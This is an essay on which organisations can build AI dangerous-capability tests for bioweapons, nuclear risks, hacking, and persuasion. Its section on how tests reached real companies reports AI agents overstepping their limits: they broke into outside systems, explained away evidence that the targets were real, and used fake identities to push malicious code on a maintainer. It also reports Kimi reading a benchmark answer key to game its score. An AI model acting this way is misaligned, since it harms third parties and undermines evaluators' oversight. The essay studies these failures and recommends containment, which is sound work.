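The two studies used models from the same period, including some of the same models, but one found a large benefit at the computer and the other found little clear benefit in the laboratory. A cheap computer study therefore can't replace an expensive laboratory study. Both results provide little evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer. Hong and colleagues published their paper six months after the trial ended, so a regulator that waited for this kind of evidence would always be judging older models.

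### The AI companies' own tests

AI companies can run trials with volunteers before releasing a model, though few had reported doing so by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven companies, credits only Anthropic with a trial. Ho and Berg mention an earlier trial for Meta's Llama 3.

Anthropic's trial gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic hired outside firms for much of the work. Two contractors supplied the participants, and the accounting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed scoring guide.

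With groups this small, one talented person can shift the result. CSIS reports that in an earlier trial, an Anthropic employee using Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91%. The company treated 80% as a sign of substantial extra risk, and the average score was below that. Outsiders also had trouble interpreting the later trial. Ho and Berg point out that people without AI scored 25% and that Anthropic's threshold for significant risk was a fivefold improvement, which would be a score of 125%. They accept that publishing the scoring guide might help an attacker, but publishing the range of possible scores would hardly help.

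Companies vary a lot in how much they test. In June 2025 Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published information about biological evaluations by xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Companies seldom run their private tests on one another's models, so nobody could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's trial.

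Anthropic now uses two thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could replace rare experts. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

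*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but criticises the evidence for it. Anthropic relied heavily on specialists who tried to get useful help from the model and then graded it. There may have been fewer than ten of them, and only three assessed help with chemical weapons. The review also estimates that, on an automated test of RNA design, the people who set the human baseline had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model might have scored higher with more resources.

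It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, though third parties had reviewed other risks. More specialists and an outside check would both help, but the specialists are harder to arrange because the CB-2 threshold concerns expertise that is rare by definition.

### Tests that involve state secrets

The case for having a government build the tests is strongest for nuclear weapons, because most of the important details are classified. A company's staff may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is correct or whether it reveals secret information.

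Anthropic turned to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA specialists began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a leading model in a top secret environment.

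After a year of this testing, Anthropic and the NNSA built a safeguard together. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that flags worrying conversations. The NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, so Anthropic tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts that it generated from examples supplied by the NNSA. NNSA staff then checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly.

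The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful, whereas nearly all real conversations are harmless, so the test was better at measuring missed harmful prompts than false alarms. Once Anthropic put the classifier into use, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second check then cleared.

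Neither the government nor Anthropic could have built this test alone. The government supplied the knowledge of what is dangerous, and Anthropic supplied the model, the engineering and an idea of how people talk to the model. Anthropic planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum, but another company would still need the NNSA's cooperation to repeat the work.

That cooperation also depends on politics. Salem (2026) reported in March, in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology immediately. An evaluation that only one agency can build is vulnerable to this kind of dispute, because the company can't take the work to another supplier.

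The US government has tried to bring its other specialists together through the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI leads. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the taskforce's founding members in November 2024 as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories joined, and by May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies. The members are supposed to develop new evaluations and benchmarks together and test models for nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological risks.

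CAISI supplies the access that these specialists would otherwise lack. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and companies often gave it models with reduced safeguards or none. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings. The evaluations cover every subject that CAISI tests, and outsiders can't tell how much of the work concerned weapons. Some of the work did concern them, since Anthropic lists red-teaming with CAISI among the biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4.5.

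The UK AI Security Institute has done more work that outsiders can see. It released Inspect, and in May 2024 it tested five leading models. Hong and colleagues cite it among the few organisations that had already tried smaller or shorter laboratory studies. Its links with the British security agencies would also let it build secret tests, but the public couldn't judge their quality.

Confidentiality can also protect a test that contains no state secrets, and a nonprofit can maintain that level of confidentiality by itself. SecureBio built ABLE, which evaluates whether agents can use biological AI tools in dangerous ways, and reserves it for independent assessments instead of licensing it openly.

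### Chemical and radiological tests

Biology gets far more attention than the other three subjects. The Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's testing, has ten sections of biological results, one section on chemical risks, and one that covers radiological and nuclear risks together. WMDP has about three times as many biology questions as chemistry questions. SecureBio combines several tests into a Bio Capabilities Index that tracks models over time, and chemistry would need many more tests before anyone could build a similar index.

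The imbalance is partly reasonable. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* stresses that biological agents can reproduce, so a small release could grow into a pandemic, which a chemical or radiological attack can't do. SecureBio stands to gain from funding for biology, but this difference is real. Biology also attracted specialised nonprofits and philanthropic money early on, which led to more tests.

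Much of the gap in public nuclear and radiological tests will probably remain, because the best tests would have to stay secret. Outsiders can still build tests on nuclear subjects that don't involve weapons design. For example, Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) presents a benchmark, built with CSIS, that tests how models respond to nuclear-policy scenarios. Building it required knowledge of foreign policy and model testing, and it doesn't measure whether a model could help someone build a bomb.

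Chemical tests look easier to improve. Chemists, like virologists, troubleshoot procedures as part of their ordinary work, so a university department or a new nonprofit could write a chemical version of SecureBio's test without classified information. Government weapons chemists could check privately that its harmless questions measure abilities that matter for weapons. The EU is already paying outside specialists for CBRN tests. A funder that wanted to do this for chemistry alone could start by hiring more experts than the three who assessed Mythos 5.1.

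## Who can build tests of hacking ability?

More kinds of organisation can build tests of hacking than of any other dangerous ability. Universities teach computer security, businesses pay specialists to look for weaknesses in their networks, governments employ hackers, and many amateurs practise in competitions. Most of the knowledge is public, because researchers usually publish the details of a flaw once the software's maker has fixed it.

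A computer can also mark most of the results. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the usual format in hacking competitions, the builder hides a secret string of text (the flag) on a machine, and a contestant who breaks in can copy it. The marking program only has to compare the contestant's answer with the flag. The builder can reset the target after each attempt and run the challenge hundreds of times without a specialist, whereas a virology question needs several specialists to agree on the answer. Fewer organisations can build the more realistic tests, which need a whole network for the model to attack.

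### Competition puzzles and known flaws

Universities built two of the best-known benchmarks. Cybench, from Stanford, uses 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. The competitions had recorded how long the fastest team took on each challenge, so the builders got a human baseline with almost no extra work. Anthropic used Cybench for its first hacking evaluations, in February 2025, and added other benchmarks as models improved, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

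CyberGym, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, covers 1,507 known flaws in 188 software projects. The model receives a program's code and a description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The marking software runs that input on the versions from before and after the flaw was fixed, and counts the answer as correct if only the earlier version crashes.

Using public material makes these tests cheap to build, but models may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the launch, points out that Astra scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or Astra may have learned about the older ones in training. Either way, the rebuilt version can again distinguish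 between strong models.

Software makers disclose new vulnerabilities all the time, so a university could keep rebuilding its test every few months if someone paid for the upkeep. Biologists have no comparable supply of new questions with known answers.

### Custom challenges and companies' own tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also started with public puzzles. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and left out most of the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore began building its own tests.

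Commercial evaluators write private challenges too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra succeeded every time on short tasks in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, where the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% and 85% respectively. On evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%, so evasion tasks can still measure progress.

A firm can write good challenges and still get a misleading ranking. The contractor Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that adding a cheap harness, the software through which a model uses tools, then closed the gap between the models. The first ranking had partly measured how well each model performed without that software.

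AI companies build tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety policies. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (well-protected) critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

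OpenAI can test whether a model can find unknown flaws in real software and whether it can attack a hardened target. Outsiders could run both tests if they had a version of the model without safeguards. In the first test, the tester also has to report any flaws to the software's makers before anyone else exploits them. The second requires a hardened target that is safe to attack, and AISI spent much of 2026 building one.

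### The UK's hardest network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls its simulated networks cyber ranges. The Last Ones, the 32-step attack described earlier, takes place on a network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI says specialists arranged the network's vulnerabilities in a chain for the attacker to follow. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack.

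On 1 December AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this time the builders planted no route for the model to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the US security firm SpecterOps helped build the range and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its security design.

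A government can contract out some of the engineering. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios, custom scenarios and hosting. A well-funded nonprofit could presumably buy the same help, but not the NCSC's knowledge of how real attacks on British organisations unfold.

Zero Energy has separate corporate, management and research areas, with protections such as a dedicated workstation for administrators and security software on individual machines. The models had to take administrative control of the research area, with no guidance beyond that goal. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking.

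| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which is consistent enough to rule out a lucky guess. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20.

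A mistake in the router's settings gave the models a head start by letting them reach protected internal systems without first breaking in from outside, though they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports AISI's view that the models in effect started from "assumed compromise". The result is therefore much better evidence that the models can take over a network from inside than that they can get into one. AISI will test the two starting points separately in the next version.

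The network also had no security team watching it, no cloud services and no real users. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But better software, a bigger budget or human guidance might have improved the models' performance, so AISI treats the result as a minimum.

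Irregular had concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's result. The head start may explain some of the difference, and Irregular and AISI may also mean different things by "hardened". A shared description of each target's defences would make such results easier to compare.

AISI thinks its result supports OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This division of work is useful because OpenAI tested its own model against its own threshold, and AISI, a public body, reached a compatible answer with a different test.

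### Building something harder

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, whose headline refers to the fastest run. But models solved it the first time AISI used it. Five people working on it full-time would have cost about $730,000, at the $350,000 a year that IFP allows for each technical employee. The real team may have been much larger or smaller, but building such a test clearly costs far more than running it.

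The pace of progress makes planning difficult. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that in February AISI estimated that models' hacking capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months. AISI tracks this with time horizons, roughly the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. At that rate, the horizon grows over *t* months by a factor of

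2^(*t*/4.7)

If the trend continued, the length of task that models can manage would slightly more than double during a five-month build. A test meant to stay hard for a further year would need tasks about 12 times as long as models could manage when the work began. Even those tasks might be too easy, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had already substantially exceeded the trend by the time of The Decoder's report.

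Adding defenders seems more promising than just adding machines. Zero Energy didn't measure whether a model could escape notice, and Irregular's scores suggest that models still find this difficult. But human defenders would be expensive. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would take about 185 hours, more than a month's full-time work for one person, and a realistic security team has several members. Automated defenders would cost less, but the builder would have to keep improving them as the attackers improved.

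AISI can also learn more from the existing test. Both Astra models solved it, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time and cost less than half as much as the other. AISI can use those figures to help estimate how cheaply an attacker could work.

Few universities could build the next Zero Energy alone, but universities could supply parts of it, such as a new service to attack or a program that detects intruders. AISI or a contractor could then assemble the parts.

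### How tests reached real companies

In 2026 several hacking tests affected real organisations because the builders had not kept the models' actions inside the test. OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that its models had used an unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment and reach Hugging Face's systems.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs and found three incidents, covering six runs, in which Claude models had got into other organisations' systems. All three happened in test environments run by Irregular. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, in a test also built by Irregular, and noted that none of the instructions had told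 Claude which systems were off limits.

Irregular's mistake affected other customers too. Pardesi and Dey (2026) report in *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* that the mistake let a Meta model exploit a vulnerability in an outside service. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that OpenAI disclosed a similar case. So one evaluator's faulty set-up caused incidents at three AI companies. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests.

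Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and pursuing the task recklessly. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models were willing to about 30% of the time, so a builder can't yet rely on the model to stop itself.

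The incident at AISI had a different cause. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker could. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet, and nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

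Faulty instructions led some of the agents to conclude that there was no permitted solution. General security monitoring picked up unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the evaluation. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Poor isolation can also invalidate the score. ComplexDiscovery describes a test that the American firm Frontier Security ran on the open-weight model Kimi. The firm had blocked most of the internet but left the code-sharing site GitHub reachable for software updates. Kimi downloaded the benchmark from GitHub and read the answer key. A program that only compares flags would mark that answer as correct, so builders also need to check how the model found it.

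### Who can isolate a test?

Anthropic now asks outsiders who test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to use, by default, a test environment with no outside connection except to the model (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It also asks them to verify this before every evaluation.

Before the test, the evaluator should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The evaluator should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to go outside the permitted area. The instructions should give orders such as "You should not access the internet" instead of telling the model that it has no access. During the test, a monitor should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and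 end the test if the model goes out of scope.

A university can meet the most important condition, isolation, fairly easily with an open-weight model by running everything on computers with no outside connection. Isolation is harder with a closed model, which needs a link to its developer's servers. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, so a small group would need automated monitoring and someone on call to respond. Academics and independent researchers who can't provide that can write the challenges and give them to a better-equipped organisation to run. This works less well for a simulated network, because the builder has to make the isolation as part of the network.

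Commercial evaluators have plenty of practice and a strong business reason to avoid another incident. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* announces new measures and a white paper on safe testing. But experience alone didn't prevent the problem, so customers should ask for an independent check of the test environment before they supply a model.

AI companies and the AI Security Institute (AISI) have the most resources for containment, but both have made mistakes. Anthropic found further faults in its internal test environments, none of which led to a break-in elsewhere. AISI has used AI models to find faulty settings in its own cloud systems, a sensible precaution that other builders could copy. It also ran the Zero Energy range with the internet off. The router mistake on that range did no harm outside it, but it shows that a good team can misconfigure a network it has spent months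 building.

Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, since real attackers can look things up and download software. Builders can restore some realism by putting common tools and documents in the test environment beforehand. For a very capable model without safeguards, that seems better than open internet access.

### Paying third parties and obliging companies

In a memo, Thurnherr and colleagues recommended that funded third parties build the tests in their cyber example, possibly alongside a legal duty on AI companies. Third parties now build many of these tests, but AI companies often pay them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has allocated more than $10 million for AI security research and evaluations. A shared fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any single company, though the money still comes from AI companies.

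The UK government worked with a contractor on the hardest public test, which was another of the memo's arrangements. The memo's example assumed ordinary black-box access, whereas AISI needed models without their usual safeguards. The memo's criteria also left out containment, which was a much smaller concern when models could do less. Funding third parties still makes sense for puzzles and custom challenges, provided the grant covers isolation and monitoring. For testing an unreleased model on a large network, a government institute working with a specialist firm now looks like the safer choice.

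In the US, companies test voluntarily. Pardesi and Dey report that the White House's planned framework for cybersecurity testing would not apply to open-weight models. That exemption is a serious gap because nobody can recall the weights after release. Haigh expects open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027.

A legal duty to build tests would work better for hacking than for most other risks, because a regulator could rerun a company's test and see whether the attack succeeds. The company should have to hand over the test environment, the harness and complete logs along with the score. Without these, the regulator could miss that a weak harness had led the test to understate a dangerous model's ability, or that a weak model had scored well by copying an answer key.

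## Who can build tests of disinformation and manipulation?

Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads on purpose. Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, sometimes without any false statements. A computer can check whether a hacking attack worked, but a false political post does harm only if people see it and believe it or act on it.

Tests of disinformation and manipulation measure whether a model will write deceptive material, whether talking to a model changes what people think or do, or whether real campaigns that use AI reach anyone. Testing a model's willingness requires prompts and a way to grade the answers. Persuasion experiments require thousands of volunteers and an ethics review. Measuring reach requires data from social media platforms and AI companies' usage logs, which outsiders rarely see.

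### Will a model write propaganda?

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would help spread claims from real state campaigns. The team works at pattrn.ai, which collects about a million articles and posts a week from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. Software extracts the claims and removes duplicates, and an AI model rates how much harm each claim would do if many people wrongly believed it.

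Each week the benchmark tests whether 17 models will write social media posts supporting 50 harmful claims. It uses four prompts for each claim, from a plain request to one that tells the model to act as a news influencer, for a total of 3,400 responses. Another AI model grades the responses, and its main verdict matched human graders' 92.3% of the time.

A model's integrity score is the share of its responses that neither repeat the claim nor make it worse. Scores ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The three Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, made the claim worse in more than 60% of their responses, for example by inventing details.

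A model that refused to write anything about politics would score 100%, so Quelle and colleagues also tried 50 harmless facts. Haiku fully complied with only 70% of those requests, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism. They then tried 50 well-documented claims critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 18% of these and 96% of the harmless ones, so censorship probably explains some of the refusals by Chinese models.

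A university or an independent researcher could build a similar test with ordinary accounts. The monitoring, which supplies new claims every week and keeps the test up to date, would be harder to copy. The existing test is only in English, and it can't show whether anyone would believe the posts.

### Can a model change what people think or do?

The largest persuasion study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), by the UK's AISI and researchers at Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. In it, 76,977 UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 models, across a politically balanced set of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

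Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while models told to use facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

The researchers also trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A test that covers only the leading companies' products would therefore miss some of the risk.

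People may change their opinion without acting on it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions after talking to a model. Persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

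Across 15 combinations of model and prompt, the ones that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. With so few combinations, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so this is weak evidence by itself. The second experiment supports it, because arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Anyone who wants to know about behaviour should therefore measure it directly, even though an opinion survey is easier.

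Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models with political campaign material. In two experiments at Yale with 19,145 people, they used seven models to argue about immigration or the minimum wage. On immigration, talking to a model raised support for a policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, probably much less than the conversations, so part of the gap may come from the extra time. The minimum-wage video failed to display, so the researchers used a figure from an earlier study instead.

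Claude models were the most persuasive overall and Grok the least. Instructions to use information cut GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, although similar instructions had made models more persuasive in the AISI study. A finding about one generation of models may not hold for the next, so test builders need to repeat these experiments.

Google DeepMind built a test of manipulation for its own Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, finance and health. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, and others talked to a model given only a hidden goal. A control group read one-sided information cards.

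In the policy conversations, the model used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its responses when told to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Yet it was often about equally effective at changing beliefs and behaviour in both cases, so counting manipulative phrases can't replace testing with volunteers, though it costs much less. Results from India also differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a British or American test may be a poor guide to other countries.

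| Study | Designed by | Funding | Participants | Ethics review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | AISI, Oxford, LSE, Stanford and MIT | Government-funded supercomputer and some Leverhulme Trust support; source of participants' pay not stated | UK adults from Prolific, a recruitment website | Oxford, AISI and MIT |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | AISI, Oxford, Stanford and LSE | Not stated | UK adults from Prolific | AISI |
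| Chen and colleagues | Yale | Coefficient Giving | People from Prolific | Yale, which judged it exempt |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Google DeepMind | Not stated, presumably the company | People from crowd-working platforms in three countries | Company board chaired by independent academics |

These experiments need large samples because the differences between models or strategies are small. The 2026 petition study had about 1,000 people for each strategy in its second experiment. For two groups of that size, the margin of error on the difference between their signing rates is at most about

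1.96 × √(0.25/1,000 + 0.25/1,000) ≈ 4.4 percentage points

The study could detect the 7.5-point difference between the best and worst strategies, but it couldn't reliably rank the ones in between. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many people.

Persuasion studies are cheap compared with laboratory trials. Participants in the petition study earned about £12 an hour. If each of the 17,950 responses took 15 minutes, the pay came to about £54,000, before bonuses and recruitment fees. At the same rate, pay for the 2025 study would have been about £230,000. Active Site probably paid more than that to just 153 people in its biology trial.

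Researchers also need less help from AI companies for persuasion tests than for weapons tests. The Yale team found only one conversation in which a model refused to argue its side, so the team didn't need versions without safeguards. A university can therefore build a good persuasion test with a grant and ordinary access to the models. Most independent researchers would struggle to pay participants or arrange an ethics review.

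### Do real campaigns reach anyone?

All these experiments paid people to take part. Both AISI studies warn that it may be hard to get people to talk politics with a chatbot without paying them. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest in the petition study that getting people's attention may be a bigger obstacle for a campaign than finding the right argument. Testing this suggestion requires evidence from real campaigns.

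When someone drafts propaganda with ChatGPT, OpenAI has a record of the prompts, the unused drafts and any internal documents they asked the chatbot to edit. AI companies therefore have evidence of misuse that outsiders can see only if the companies choose to publish it.

OpenAI has disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since 2024, according to *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank* (Tom's Hardware). The company rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories based on how far a campaign spreads and its impact.

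The highest rating OpenAI has given is a five, for a Russian operation it described in October 2026. The operation ran a fake research centre aimed at Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the centre's local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and that the campaign had probably prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The operators used ChatGPT to write reports, and OpenAI learned about the centre from those reports. OpenAI did not disclose how many accounts it had banned or who was ultimately behind them.

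The operators' reports are poor evidence that their campaigns worked, because the operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, even if they had played no part in them. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* adds that internal reports seemed to exaggerate the campaigns' effects through misleading calculations. An AI company can see what people ask its model to do, but it needs other sources to find out what effect those people had.

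A model's developer can sometimes match its records to public posts. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* describes a case in which one prompt produced seven tweets, which six accounts posted. The tweets' views ranged from 57 to over 150,000, and the accounts' follower counts ranged from 827 to more than 600,000, so the audience probably depended more on the account than on the model's writing.

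CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that OpenAI judged two other campaigns, both linked to China, to have gained little or no authentic engagement. The fake Israeli think tank also had a small audience. Its operators used ChatGPT mainly for promotional posts, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled were copied from real academics, so anyone looking only at the chat logs would have missed most of what the think tank published.

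Outsiders can reconstruct part of a campaign from public material by tracing copied articles, counting views and looking for accounts that post the same text. In an Iranian operation that placed nearly 100 articles under fake journalists' names, a platform's public settings showed that some of the supposedly Western writers' accounts were based in Iran. But outsiders usually can't tell which posts came from an AI model, and they can't work out how many campaigns the companies missed. An operator running a small open-weight model on its own computer leaves no record at any AI company.

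Simulation is one way to work without private data. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates whole campaigns on an artificial social network, tracks which simulated users see each post, and compares them with a matched baseline. A university can use this to study how a campaign might be organised, but not to estimate real-world persuasion. To measure real reach, a builder would need an AI company's logs to identify the posts and a platform's data to compare their audience with that of similar posts written by people.

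### Who decides what counts as disinformation?

Governments are poorly placed to build disinformation tests because many of the disputed claims are about them. If a state institute wrote a list of false political claims, and AI companies trained their models to reject everything on it, the list would become a form of official truth. A later government could add criticism it disliked to the list.

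Many of the claims are also hard to classify. One of the China-linked campaigns blamed AI data centres for American families' rising electricity bills, a complaint that many Americans were already making. Quelle and colleagues cite Russian campaigns that call a Ukrainian victory impossible, a prediction that nobody can yet prove false.

InfoOps Bench partly avoids the problem by choosing claims according to who spreads them, although it leaves out claims that its fact-checking model rates as true. Someone still has to choose which states to monitor, and Quelle and colleagues chose Russia, China and Iran because they are authoritarian and their operations are well documented. That choice is reasonable for a private group, but a government using the same method would be unlikely to include itself or its allies.

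One reply is that governments can measure persuasion without judging truth. In the 2025 AISI study, researchers measured persuasion by how much people's opinions changed. They separately checked 466,769 of the models' claims, mostly with an AI fact-checker, and rated 81% of them accurate. They could have skipped this check and still learned which models and methods were most persuasive. They also found that telling a model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

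I find this reply convincing for measuring how persuasive a model is, but not for deciding whether its persuasion is harmful.

A test that measured only persuasion would also give a high score to a chatbot that talked people into useful medical check-ups. It would miss inaccurate claims too, even though accuracy often fell as persuasiveness rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions.

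Google DeepMind's graders looked for eight manipulative tactics, including false promises and false urgency, whichever side the model argued for. A public body could defend a list of unfair tactics more easily than a list of false opinions, though people would still disagree about when an appeal to fear is unfair.

Measuring persuasion isn't politically neutral either. The petitions in the 2026 study were real, and several asked the government to change its policies, for example by letting asylum seekers work. The published effects imply that the experiments added roughly 2,400 signatures across ten petitions. Opponents of those causes could reasonably object to a government institute's involvement. Google DeepMind avoided this problem by inventing the organisations behind its petitions, but it had to deceive its participants and tell them afterwards.

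### Safety frameworks and the EU code

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs in their frameworks for severe risks. In April 2025 OpenAI moved it out of its Preparedness Framework and now relies on its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The change probably gives OpenAI less reason to build persuasion experiments before a release, though it still publishes threat reports. Google DeepMind, by contrast, included manipulation results in its safety framework report on Gemini 3 Pro.

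The EU's Code of Practice is stricter. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies following the code must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. The EU also has a contract for outside work on manipulation.

Builders can't directly test for everything European law is meant to prevent. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the AI Act bans certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. No ethics board should let researchers inflict such harm on volunteers, so experiments have to use small stakes, such as a bonus of a few pounds, and regulators have to judge what the results imply for larger ones.

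### Applying the two-step sort

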